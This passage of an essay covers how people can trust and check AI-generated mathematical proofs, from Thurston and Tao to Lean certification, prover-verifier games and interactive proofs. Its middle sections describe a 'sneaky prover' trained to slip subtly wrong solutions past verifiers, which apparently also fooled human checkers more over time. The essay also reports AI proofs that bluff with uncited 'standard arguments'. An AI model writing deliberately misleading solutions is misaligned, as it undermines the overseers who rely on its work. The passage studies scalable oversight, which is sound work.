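Thurston also thought that people were rather bad at confirming that each step of a proof is formally correct but quite good at sensing where an argument is weak, so mathematics was reliable mainly because people thought critically about its ideas. He supported formalising mathematics but considered formal proofs out of reach for the time being, which was a fair assessment in 1994. A kernel now does the formal checking that he thought people did badly, so his view gives no reason today to wait for an explanation before believing a theorem.

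In *As Thurston Says* (2020), Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor object to the way many people quote the essay as though Thurston had spoken for the whole profession. They compare him with equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers and describe their work very differently. Thurston also had a personal stake, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised him for announcing a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without a complete written proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that he never fully published one. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but thought he had steered the discussion away from reliability. They suggested that his account might fit other sciences better, because those have weaker tools for establishing that a result is right.

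### Tao's five stages

Tao's essay is based on a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He argues that mathematicians have many goals, such as training students and developing theories, but have long judged their progress by one of them, solving open problems. This worked because progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Tao expects it to stop working because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. AI systems are unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it was meant to measure, and AI companies profit from results that make good headlines.

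He shows what the stand-in leaves out by writing down the goal of problem-solving and then revising it four times. The first version is to solve as many open problems as possible. Anyone who pursued only this would produce many wrong proofs, which mathematicians with public email addresses already receive regularly. So he adds that the solutions must be verified.

AI systems can increasingly do both, but they might produce a long, verified proof that nobody understands, including the person who asked for it. When Tao wrote, a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already held dozens of AI-generated submissions, and some of the submitters had said they were not qualified to check them. His next version therefore requires authors to communicate the result clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.

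He thinks clear writing is still not enough, and warns that too much polish can hide which steps are hard. He adds that the community must have digested and accepted the result, because other mathematicians have to use it in their own work. This depends on editors, referees and readers as well as on authors and their tools. By this point he has also dropped the words "as many as possible".

The last revision requires the result to become part of the definitive theory of its field. Mathematicians find the most natural general form of the theorem, replace its first proof with a better one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students. Tao considers this the slowest stage and the most valuable. He adds that AI systems succeed because they trained on theories that mathematicians had rebuilt in this way.

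Work on a proof, once a single step, has split into five: generating the proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting it accepted and working it into the standard theory. AI speeds up the early stages much more than the late ones, so proofs pile up in between. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first with a proof and more for the later work. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to others.

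The rule is less demanding than it may sound, because a talk can leave out most of a proof. In August, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge obtained a result about fluid equations with help from AI and Lean. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Buckmaster explained the result's main ideas to Tao in half an hour by phone.

Alpöge's Riemann proof did not meet this standard when he released it in November. He first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he then admitted that the figure was a joke and said he had assumed he could not produce anything readable. The real length is about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at twenty pages a day.

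If Alpöge had followed Tao's rule, though, nobody else would have known that the hypothesis was true, and the mathematicians now trying to explain the proof could not have started. The rule makes good sense for journals, which have to decide what deserves a referee's time, but it makes less sense as a reason to keep a certified proof private.

### Answers and solutions

*After Math* (2026), by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, appeared on Tao's blog four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. De Toffoli and Duede think part of the trouble is that the word "proof" means two different things. A logical proof is a valid deduction that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives experts ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. Until recently, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it,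 so mathematicians could use one word for both. An AI system can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

On this account, OpenAI had answered the Navier–Stokes question but had not clearly solved the problem, because a solution needs a proof of both kinds. De Toffoli and Duede quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which wants a proof because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding". They are equally strict when an author has a grand idea but has not established that the theorem is true. Their example is Thurston's incompletely written theorem, which Jaffe and Quinn had called a roadblock for other mathematicians.

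The Navier–Stokes case is debatable, since OpenAI also released a written proof that specialists can study. The Riemann proof fits the description better. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that an ordinary proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because a reader can in principle check every step. A supervisor who reruns the kernels gets part of this benefit but still has to trust the programs.

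Mathematicians had begun to write down such expectations before either result. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, lists certainty and understanding among the things that proofs provide. It holds only the human authors responsible for the correctness of published work. It calls on mathematical organisations to set standards for AI-generated results, which might include "human descriptions of central arguments" and, where appropriate, formal verification.

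This is milder than Tao's rule, and it leaves room for disagreement about what to do with an unexplained theorem. The Mathlib Initiative endorsed the Declaration in September and in November helped certify a Riemann proof that had no such description. These actions are consistent because the Initiative vouched only for the truth of the theorem. Still, it is hard to see how anyone can take responsibility for an argument nobody has read, except by relying on the kernels. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, agrees with much of what the document says about values but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics.

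### Credit for something other than theorems

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), the former research mathematician David Bessis explains why mathematicians would give most of their rewards to people who proved theorems if understanding was always the real aim. He argues that concepts were the valuable product, but their value is hard to judge, while anyone in the field can see whether a famous problem has been solved. Because people could seldom solve a hard problem without a new concept, he says, a theorem was good evidence that its author had found one.

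In his own career, the two were loosely connected. The theorem he considers his second best took only a few pages to prove once he had found the right definitions, and he never submitted the paper to a journal. Other mathematicians adopted the definitions, which appeared in a 700-page book. He became known for a different result, which used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

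AI systems can now earn the reward without supplying the concept. Math Inc used its AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, in about 200,000 lines of Lean. A group of mathematicians who had been working on the same project for years were angry. The code was correct, but it had no general definitions or reusable parts, so it could not be added to Mathlib. Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first, so anyone who redid the work properly would get little credit. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, such as Mathlib, and a layer of true but incomprehensible results that he calls "Mathslop".

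He also imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean, and worried that mathematicians who objected would look like sore losers. The real proof came seven months later and was more than eight times as long. His view that AI systems had almost no ability to turn a raw formal proof into well-organised mathematics soon became outdated, because Claude and its users produced the two shorter versions of the Riemann proof in only five days. Neither version is yet the kind of general, reusable theory he had in mind.

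Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that mathematicians reward a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. A proof usually begins with definitions, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves. The writer may start from a natural but wrong idea and repair it, and should also show why the theorem was worth asking about. Timothy Gowers spent roughly half his working time for five years editing a book full of such explanations, and said that having a Fields Medal made him feel freer to do it.

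Sanderson admits that judging these explanations is partly subjective, and that there will never be a program like Lean to check them. That hardly matters to a university deciding whom to promote, but it would be a serious problem for a supervisor who wanted to rely on an explanation and had nothing like Lean's kernel to verify it.

### Knowing a theorem that nobody has followed

None of this shows that a supervisor needs to understand a proof before believing the theorem, and there is a good philosophical case that she does not. Duede himself makes that case with Kevin Davey in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, which builds on Tyler Burge's defence of the four-colour proof. Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has always been right, other people have good grounds for believing the next announcement, but they are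 trusting the genius as they would a reliable instrument. Duede and Davey think that people who merely believe an AI system are in the same position.

If the system also stores a formal proof, however, people can check it with a program they fully understand. Like Appel and Haken's program, the checker carries out reasoning that people could do themselves with enough time. If it accepts the proof, they therefore have mathematical knowledge that a correct proof exists, and the theorem follows. Duede can consistently hold that a proof checked this way gives knowledge but falls short of a solution, since mathematicians want more than knowledge.

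Tanswell and Berg disagree in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (2025). They argue that a language model may not have learned the same concepts human mathematicians use, even if its answers have matched theirs so far. In their view, neither computer verification nor human checking can turn its output into properly mathematical justification. They also point out that a method can be reliable without producing a proof. The Miller–Rabin test can show that a number is prime with an arbitrarily small chance of error, perhaps smaller than that of a published proof, yet mathematicians do not count it as proof.

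The worry about concepts is serious when an AI system writes its own definitions. It applies much less to the Riemann proof, because people had written and vetted the statement beforehand. Programmers routinely, and rightly, use tests like Miller–Rabin to choose primes for encryption. A supervisor likewise needs to know how probable an error is, whatever philosophers call the evidence.

Chess is a more familiar case of reliance without understanding, since players now routinely accept an engine's evaluation of a position without being given reasons. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes announcement a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Bessis rejects the comparison, as do De Toffoli and Duede, because chess is a game to be won, while mathematicians also invent concepts and choose which questions to ask.

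They are right that nobody can "win" mathematics, but this does not settle whether people can rely on a machine's results. Another difference matters more to a supervisor. The rules of chess fix what counts as checkmate, so nobody has to check before each game that the engine has been given the right goal. In mathematics, every new theorem needs its own formal statement, which somebody has to check.

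Some people, including Timothy Nguyen, welcome the prospect of truths beyond human understanding. People who share that attitude can still ask what a supervisor loses by not understanding those truths.

### What understanding adds for a supervisor

Without an explanation, people may not notice that a theorem is empty because its conditions contradict one another. If an AI system proved such a theorem about the safety of a power station, anyone who tried to give Tao's expert talk on it would have to tell the audience that it applied to no cases. An explanation also shows where the proof uses each condition, and an unused condition is a reason to look at the statement again.

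An easier way to catch this mistake is to ask the system for one example that meets all the conditions and have the kernel check it. Understanding is more useful against mistakes that nobody has thought to test for.

An explanation also helps people see what else follows from a result. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all of OpenAI's October papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value, though he allows that people could leave this to AI as well. The unexpected uses that a supervisor has to consider include dangerous ones. A proof about whole numbers might contain a method that also breaks a widely used code, and nobody could tell this from the formal statement. The supervisor could ask another AI system to search for such uses. She could check the method if it found one, but she would usually have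 to trust a report that there were none.

Explanation also affects whether a theorem is safe to use. Bessis values understanding, but he would spend ten billion dollars of computing on the equations that describe plasma in a fusion reactor if this brought fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the result for another century or two. He would not say the same about the Riemann hypothesis. His exception is reasonable as long as the equations describe the reactor accurately. A real reactor will depart from them a little. An engineer who knew why the plasma stays in place could guess which departures matter, while one with only the certificate would need a new theorem or an experiment for each departure. AI might supply the theorems quickly, but someone would still have to think of the departures to check.

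So a supervisor can believe a certified theorem without understanding its proof, and can often ask a machine further questions if she knows which ones to ask. Mathematicians have mostly learned which questions to ask by working through proofs. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields Medallist, worries in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI could deprive them of this direct experience of understanding.

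Thurston caused something similar on a small scale as a young man. He proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than he could write them up. Some mathematicians told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the subject. Within a couple of years, they were advising one another to stay out of it, and graduate students stopped studying it.

Thurston thought people left foliations because outsiders found his papers very hard to learn from and the system of credit left too little for others to gain, not because the interesting questions had run out. He thought that by 1994 few people still understood the subject as well as specialists had when he was working on it. This happened even though his theorems were correct and he was only one person. If hundreds of unexplained results a day had the same effect on other subjects, those subjects would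 also lose the people who could tell whether the next formal statement was the right one.

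## Third view: train the system to explain itself to a weaker checker

If unexplained proofs leave people less able to judge the next formal statement, one remedy is for the system that found the proofs to explain them. Asking it to do so may not be enough. Developers train AI models by rewarding some outputs more than others, and Gamburd points out that in mathematics the most important reward is the proof checker's verdict. That verdict doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the proof, so this reward doesn't favour proofs that people can read. Supporters of the third view want developers to reward a system more when a weaker checker can tell from its explanation whether it is right.

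### What happens when only the answer counts

The main experiment on this idea used school arithmetic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family in the ordinary way, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its written solutions grew longer because it solved each problem several times over. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

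The OpenAI researchers then paid contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. The contractors were reliable on solutions that the model had written before the training. On later solutions they were slower and made more mistakes, especially on problems that the model itself often got wrong, where a supervisor most needs to catch errors.

The solutions had lost legibility, which is how reliably a given verifier can tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them. A text can be legible to a specialist but not to a contractor in a hurry. A legible solution only has to let the reader check the answer, even if it doesn't describe how the model found it, so this standard is lower than what Thurston or Tao would ask of an explanation.

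### The game

Cem Anil, Guodong Zhang, Yuhuai Wu and Roger Grosse introduced prover-verifier games in 2021. They trained a prover to argue convincingly for "yes" on yes-or-no questions, even when the correct answer was no. A verifier facing such a prover can learn to insist on evidence that exists only when the answer is yes. They proved that some versions of the game have better outcomes than others, and got promising results on toy problems.

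Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to problems with many possible answers. A large language model is instructed to play the prover in one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. In both roles it should get the verifier to accept its solution, but the helpful prover's answer should be right and the sneaky prover's should be wrong. The verifier, a much smaller model, reads a problem and one solution and scores the solution without being told which role produced it.

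Suppose a baker makes 48 rolls, sells half in the morning and sells a third of the rest in the afternoon. A helpful prover might write that 24 rolls remain after the morning, that a third of 24 is 8, and that 16 are left. A sneaky prover might write that the baker sells 24 rolls in the morning and a third of 48, which is 16, in the afternoon, leaving 8. The arithmetic in the second solution is right, but it takes a third of the whole batch instead of a third of the rest, and somebody reading quickly could miss that.

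The verifier's training rewards it for scoring right solutions above wrong ones. The prover's reward depends on its role, on whether its answer is right, and on how its score compares with the average for a batch of its solutions to the same problem. In the version that worked best, the rewards look like this:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
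|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 points above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong answer | 2 points above average | −2 | +2 |
| Either | Average or below | −1 | −1 |

The last row pushes the prover to be convincing before anything else. The researchers also tried a reward that put the role first, so that a helpful prover with a wrong answer always got the same low reward, but training went worse. They suspect that the prover quickly adopted a different writing style for each role, so the verifier could tell the roles apart by style and learned little about mistakes.

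Training alternates between the two models:

1. The researchers train a verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. They train the prover against this verifier, in both roles.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the collection, reset both models and begin the next round.

Only the collection of solutions carries over, so each new verifier learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones. After training on enough solutions like the one that leaves 8 rolls, a verifier should start checking what "the rest" refers to. Training would then reward the helpful prover for stating outright that 24 rolls remain, which also helps a human reader.

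### What the theorem says

The ideal result would have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier fully accepts every solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. In symbols, let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for solution z to problem x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let h be the helpful prover:

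- Completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every prover p of the same kind, if p(x) is wrong then v(x, p(x)) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that these properties hold exactly when the players are in a particular kind of equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy. In this one, the verifier first commits to a way of scoring, knowing that the provers will then choose their best replies.

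The main part of the proof starts from a verifier that scores every right solution 1 and every wrong solution 0. Such a verifier would make no errors against any prover, so the verifier at equilibrium must make none either. If it gave some wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover could reply with that solution and cause an error. It must therefore score every wrong solution 0, which is soundness. Completeness follows because a helpful prover with a wrong answer could always increase its reward by switching to a right one, which a verifier that makes no errors has to accept.

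The order of play matters because, if the provers committed first, the verifier would only have to reject the wrong solutions they had already chosen, and it might accept many other wrong ones.

The theorem offers limited reassurance about weak supervisors. It assumes that the sneaky prover can find any wrong solution that exists, which real training does not guarantee. It also assumes that a perfect verifier is possible, when the question is whether a weak verifier can judge a strong prover. The theorem shows that the game rewards the right behaviour, but experiments are needed to find out how close a small model gets to it.

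### The results on school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers to attack them. They measured each model's size by the computing used to train it. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the last of the five rounds. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were wrong.

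Training worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier ten times smaller than the bottom of that range, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. When the two were the same size, the prover was accurate but its solutions were again hard to check. The researchers suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to do the job, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very like itself. They could not rule out that different training settings would have fixed both problems.

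The prover trained in the game solved about 60 per cent of the test problems, compared with 80 per cent for the one rewarded only for right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy from training for legibility a "legibility tax". Few people would accept such a loss in a system meant to prove new theorems.

The contractors' results were the most interesting because the prover had not been trained on their judgments. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. Training against a small model had kept the solutions readable for people while the prover improved.

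The sneaky prover's early solutions contained obvious blunders, but its later ones were correct except for one small flaw, such as a sentence of the problem turned into the wrong equation. The contractors' accuracy on these solutions fell from round to round. Training thus made the small verifier harder to fool but apparently made people easier to fool. This part of the study was a pilot with acknowledged design flaws, and a company would deploy only the helpful prover. However, both provers are the same model, trained in one run and given different instructions.

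### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax arose because the model had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier would read, so it could not use rough notes or abandon a false start. They proposed training one model to solve problems and another to make its working readable.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator received the true answer and had to argue for a different one. Kim and Lee also corrected the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept the solution whenever the answer is right,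 but the system may get some problems wrong, as every real system does.

They used small, old models, with about 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right only 22.3 per cent of the time. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 per cent of cases, and its solutions became shorter and better organised during training.

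This nearly removes the loss of accuracy, but the ordinary prover had no room to think before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say may explain part of its poor score. They showed that the translations keep the right answers, but ran no tests with people to see whether the translations are easier to check. Even by their own reading, legibility improved little when they used a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters.

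A translator can also make a wrong answer look better. The solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the problems, and the translator had to keep those answers too. Kim and Lee partly dealt with this through the reward. When the solver's answer is wrong and the translation scores above average, a higher score lowers the translator's reward. This works in training, where the researchers know the right answers, but they can only hope the translator will behave the same way on problems where nobody knows them.

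This division of work suits formal mathematics. The Riemann proof is already finished and certified, so a translator would risk nothing by rewriting it. The shorter Lean versions that Sernau and colleagues produced with Claude are a kind of translation, and the kernel can confirm that each still proves the theorem.

Training a system to explain a proof in ordinary language is harder, because both experiments relied on a program that compared final answers. Such a program can check whether a solution leaves the baker with 16 rolls. But every attempted explanation of the Riemann proof ends with the same true statement, so the program would mark all of them correct, however bad the reasoning. The certificate can't be used to grade the explanations either, because it covers only the Lean proof.

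A developer could get round this by using statements whose truth is not obvious to the verifier. The kernel would certify some of the statements and the negations of the others, and the sneaky prover would argue for the false ones. Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem would be a good false statement to use. Alternatively, an AI system could formalise each explanation and have the kernel check it for gaps, though this might reward writing that spells out every detail but obscures the main idea. Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee tried anything like this, and moving from school arithmetic to research proofs would still be a large step.

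### How well current systems explain

The best evidence on how current systems write comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have found but not published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten such problems to four systems in the spring. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, programs that call publicly available models many times and combine the results. About 30 experts refereed the 39 solutions much as a journal would, without knowing which system wrote each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed at most minor revisions.

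The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions gave meticulous detail on routine steps and too little on the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a crucial claim to "standard arguments" without giving them. Others cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them. One problem was a variation on a theorem by the geometer Richard Schwartz about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Several solutions reused phrases, terms and even labels from his published proof without citing it.

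A reader checking a proof needs the most help at the hard steps, so this is nearly the worst way to distribute the detail. It also makes it hard to tell an honest gap from a bluff. When a human expert writes that something is standard, a referee can usually assume the author could supply the argument if asked. The referees found that this assumption often failed for AI systems.

However, the grades are a poor measure of how well the proofs were written. The organisers told referees to give most weight to correctness and to grade a correct and comprehensible solution no lower than "minor revisions" even if its exposition was very bad, so a poorly written proof could still pass.

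First Proof changed this for its next test, in October. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, again without knowing which of the five systems had written each solution. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the best system, an academic harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Exposition was still "generally weak", and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that four of its solutions received full marks for exposition. The problems and the scoring had changed since the spring, so the two tests cannot show how fast the writing is improving. The October scores show that a system can be very good at finding proofs and still explain them unevenly.

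Mathematicians who looked at OpenAI's October papers had a similar impression. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton wrote that a cursory glance suggested the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". He expected checking and digesting the ones he cared about to take months.

Like the First Proof referees, Tao complains about misplaced detail. He adds that AI-written proofs often lack the overview a reader needs to decide whether the argument is worth reading. He expects AI systems to get much better at exposition, but he is not sure that training for it would produce what mathematicians need. People writing up a proof tend to leave signs of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to judge where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes,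 and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

This is a good objection to using a small verifier's score as the only target. The score rewards text that is easy to check, but a student may learn more from text that is harder to check. The objection matters less for a supervisor, who mainly wants to know whether the result is right. But a supervisor also needs to know which parts need the closest checking, and training doesn't encourage the prover to point them out unless it rewards doing so.

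### Autoexplanation

William Farmer, a computer scientist at McMaster University, calls the missing capability autoexplanation. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (Farmer, 2026) describes it as the automatic translation of formal mathematics written to certify a result into formal mathematics written to communicate it. This is roughly the reverse of autoformalisation, and Farmer expects it to be much harder.

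Farmer distinguishes autoexplanation from translating code into English, which is relatively easy. The Lean proof about even numbers becomes "Let a and b be even. Choose m with a = m + m and k with b = k + k. Then m + k is half of a + b." This is a good explanation of a three-line proof. Translating the Riemann proof the same way, even in its 76,000-line version, would produce an enormous book of true sentences with no sign of which ones contain the ideas, so the English would be as much a certificate as the code was.

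Farmer argues that a real explanation depends on the surrounding mathematics and on who will read it. A number theorist reading a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would want to know which step got past the obstacle that had stopped earlier attempts, and would not need a definition of the zeta function. A physicist might need the definition and care little about the obstacle. Autoformalisation doesn't have to suit different readers, because its output always goes to Lean's kernel. The output of a prover-verifier game also goes to a single checker, the small verifier, so at best the game teaches a system to explain things to that verifier.

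Farmer goes further and says that effective explanation requires human creativity and intelligence. He gives little argument for this, and until recently people said similar things about proving hard theorems. It would seem odd if a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis but not explain how the proof works.

Part of the answer is that proving and explaining are different skills, in people as well as machines. Bourgain was a great mathematician whose papers frustrated Tao, and most outsiders could not follow Thurston's papers on foliations. Incentives probably explain more. A system that gets its reward from a kernel can make millions of attempts and learn at once which ones succeeded. No comparable check exists for explanations, and asking experts is slow and expensive. The prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for right answers wrote readable solutions at first but later stopped,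 which suggests that poor writing can come from the training rather than from a limit on the model's ability.

The October citation scores support the same conclusion. Referees judged that four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven for ProofCouncil, which uses Astra along with other models. Current models could evidently find some of the missing citations when a program made them search.

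Companies have reason to work on this, since mathematicians are among their most demanding users. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes an early, informal division of labour for the project's first set of problems. One model found the solutions, and staff passed them back and forth between that model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. Kim and Lee's translator does a similar job, but they trained it against a verifier that could be fooled, while OpenAI asked for tidier text. Tidying alone could make a bad proof look like a good one.

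### Whether people can check what a small model can check

The approach assumes that people can check whatever a small model can check. Developers use the small model because it is cheap, fast and always available, but a supervisor cares about its score only as a prediction of how well people would check the same proofs.

The contractors' results support the assumption for school arithmetic, but another result from the same study counts against it. In a variant of the training, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover for a high score whether or not its answer was right. The verifiers grew somewhat more robust over the rounds, but the contractors became no better at judging the solutions. These data also came from a flawed pilot, so they are only weak evidence that a verifier can improve without any benefit to people.

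A more basic difficulty is that the contractors were weaker than the prover only because of the time limit. They could have solved the baker's problem themselves in a minute or two. A mathematician checking the Riemann proof is also short of time, but may lack concepts that the proof uses. We can learn a good deal from hurried people about checking with too little time, but very little about checking without the necessary concepts.

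People and small models also have different weaknesses. A small model can read 60,000 pages, so a system trained to satisfy one might write explanations so long that no person would finish them. Kim and Lee's translations became shorter, but they started from school problems, not from a proof of that length. A mathematician may notice at once that an argument would also prove something known to be false, and so needs less help than a small model with certain kinds of mistake.

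Expert checking is itself unreliable and expensive. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the solutions from First Proof's second test to measure how well AI systems find errors. The paper excluded one system whose proofs were full of mistakes, then kept only the proofs on which the human referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Some of the disagreements may have been about whether an error was minor or major, but they arose even though the referees were specialists who read at most twelve pages at a time and could question one another.

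Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". At the refereeing meeting, 30 experts spent two days on 39 solutions. At that rate, OpenAI's 719 October papers would take about 1,100 days of expert time, even if none were longer than twelve pages. Testing whether training has made research proofs more legible to people will require many such days, along with proofs that contain known errors.

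The assumption also has to hold as provers improve. In the 2024 experiment, training broke down when the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. If that limit is real, developers will have to use a larger verifier each time they build a larger prover. Human supervisors will not improve to match, so at some point the "weak" verifier will be better at mathematics than any of them, and they may be unable to follow an explanation that the verifier accepts.

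## Fourth view: people should check by working with the system

In passive checking, a person only reads a system's explanations and can do little except accept or reject them, however well a developer has trained the system to write. Supporters of the fourth view prefer collaborative checking, in which a person tests a result by working on it with the system. Part of the case for it comes from a 1990 theorem about how much a verifier can gain by asking questions.

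### What a questioner can check and a reader cannot

Suppose a prover claims that a large map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Finding such a colouring may take an extremely long time, but a verifier can check a finished one by looking at each border once. NP is the class of problems like this, where every yes answer has a proof short enough for a verifier with limited time to read and check.

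Other claims seem to have no short proof. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two sides of the board. Suppose the prover claims that the player to move can force a win from some position on a huge board. A written strategy would need a response to every sequence of moves the opponent could make, and could easily be too long to write down.

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, asked what a verifier could check by questioning the prover. The verifier chooses some questions at random and accepts a tiny risk of being fooled. The problems that a limited verifier can check this way form the class IP, short for interactive proofs. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP is the same as PSPACE, the class of problems a computer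 can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the Hex problem and everything in NP, and computer scientists generally believe it is much larger than NP.

The verifier in these results does not trust the prover and could not solve the problem alone. The verifier gains from interaction only if the prover does not know the questions in advance. A prover that could predict every question could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the verifier would gain nothing over reading a written proof.

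### A small example

The method behind Shamir's theorem is the sum-check protocol. Take g(x, y) = x + 2xy and work modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 4 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true, and a verifier could simply add them. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ values, and the verifier would need a method like this one:

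1. The prover sends a formula for the sum with x left open. An honest prover sends 4x, because g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 3x.
2. The verifier puts 0 and 1 into the formula and adds the results. This gives 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 6 for x, say 5. The formula gives 20, which is 6 modulo 7, so the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
4. The prover sends a formula for g(5, y), which is 5 + 10y, or 5 + 3y modulo 7. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 8. They add up to 13, which is 6 modulo 7, as required.
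5. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 2. The formula gives 11, which is 4 modulo 7. The verifier works out g(5, 2) directly, gets 25, which is also 4, and accepts.

If the prover instead claims that the sum is 5, the verifier would reject the true formula, 4x, at once because it adds up to 4. The prover has to send a false formula that adds up to 5, such as 5x. Two different formulas for straight lines agree at no more than one value, and 4x and 5x agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 5, the false formula gives 25, which is 4 modulo 7, while the correct value is 6. The prover now has to defend the false value 4 with a second false formula. It might send 5 + y, which adds up to 4 but agrees with the true formula, 5 + 3y, only at 0. If the verifier then picks 2, the false formula gives 0, the direct calculation gives 4, and the verifier rejects the claim.

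The prover escapes only if the verifier picks the one bad value in either round. The chance of that is 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/7) = 13/49, or about 27 per cent. The numbers from 0 to 6 with this arithmetic form a field. A larger field makes escape less likely, because each round still has at most one bad value, but the verifier has more values to pick from. With a prime p in place of 7, the chance is less than 2/p, which is about one in 500,000 for a prime just above a million.

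### Certainty without an explanation

A verifier can become certain in this way without learning why the claim is true. Suppose the prover has a three-colouring of a map and wants to keep it secret. The prover swaps the colours at random and covers every region. The verifier chooses a border, and the prover uncovers the two regions on either side, which should have different colours. Then the prover covers them, swaps the colours again and lets the verifier choose another border.

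If the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists, at least one border must fail in every round, so the verifier has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding a failure each time. The prover's chance of passing 1,000 rounds is about one in 23,000. If a valid colouring does exist, the verifier learns only that it exists, because the colours change between rounds.

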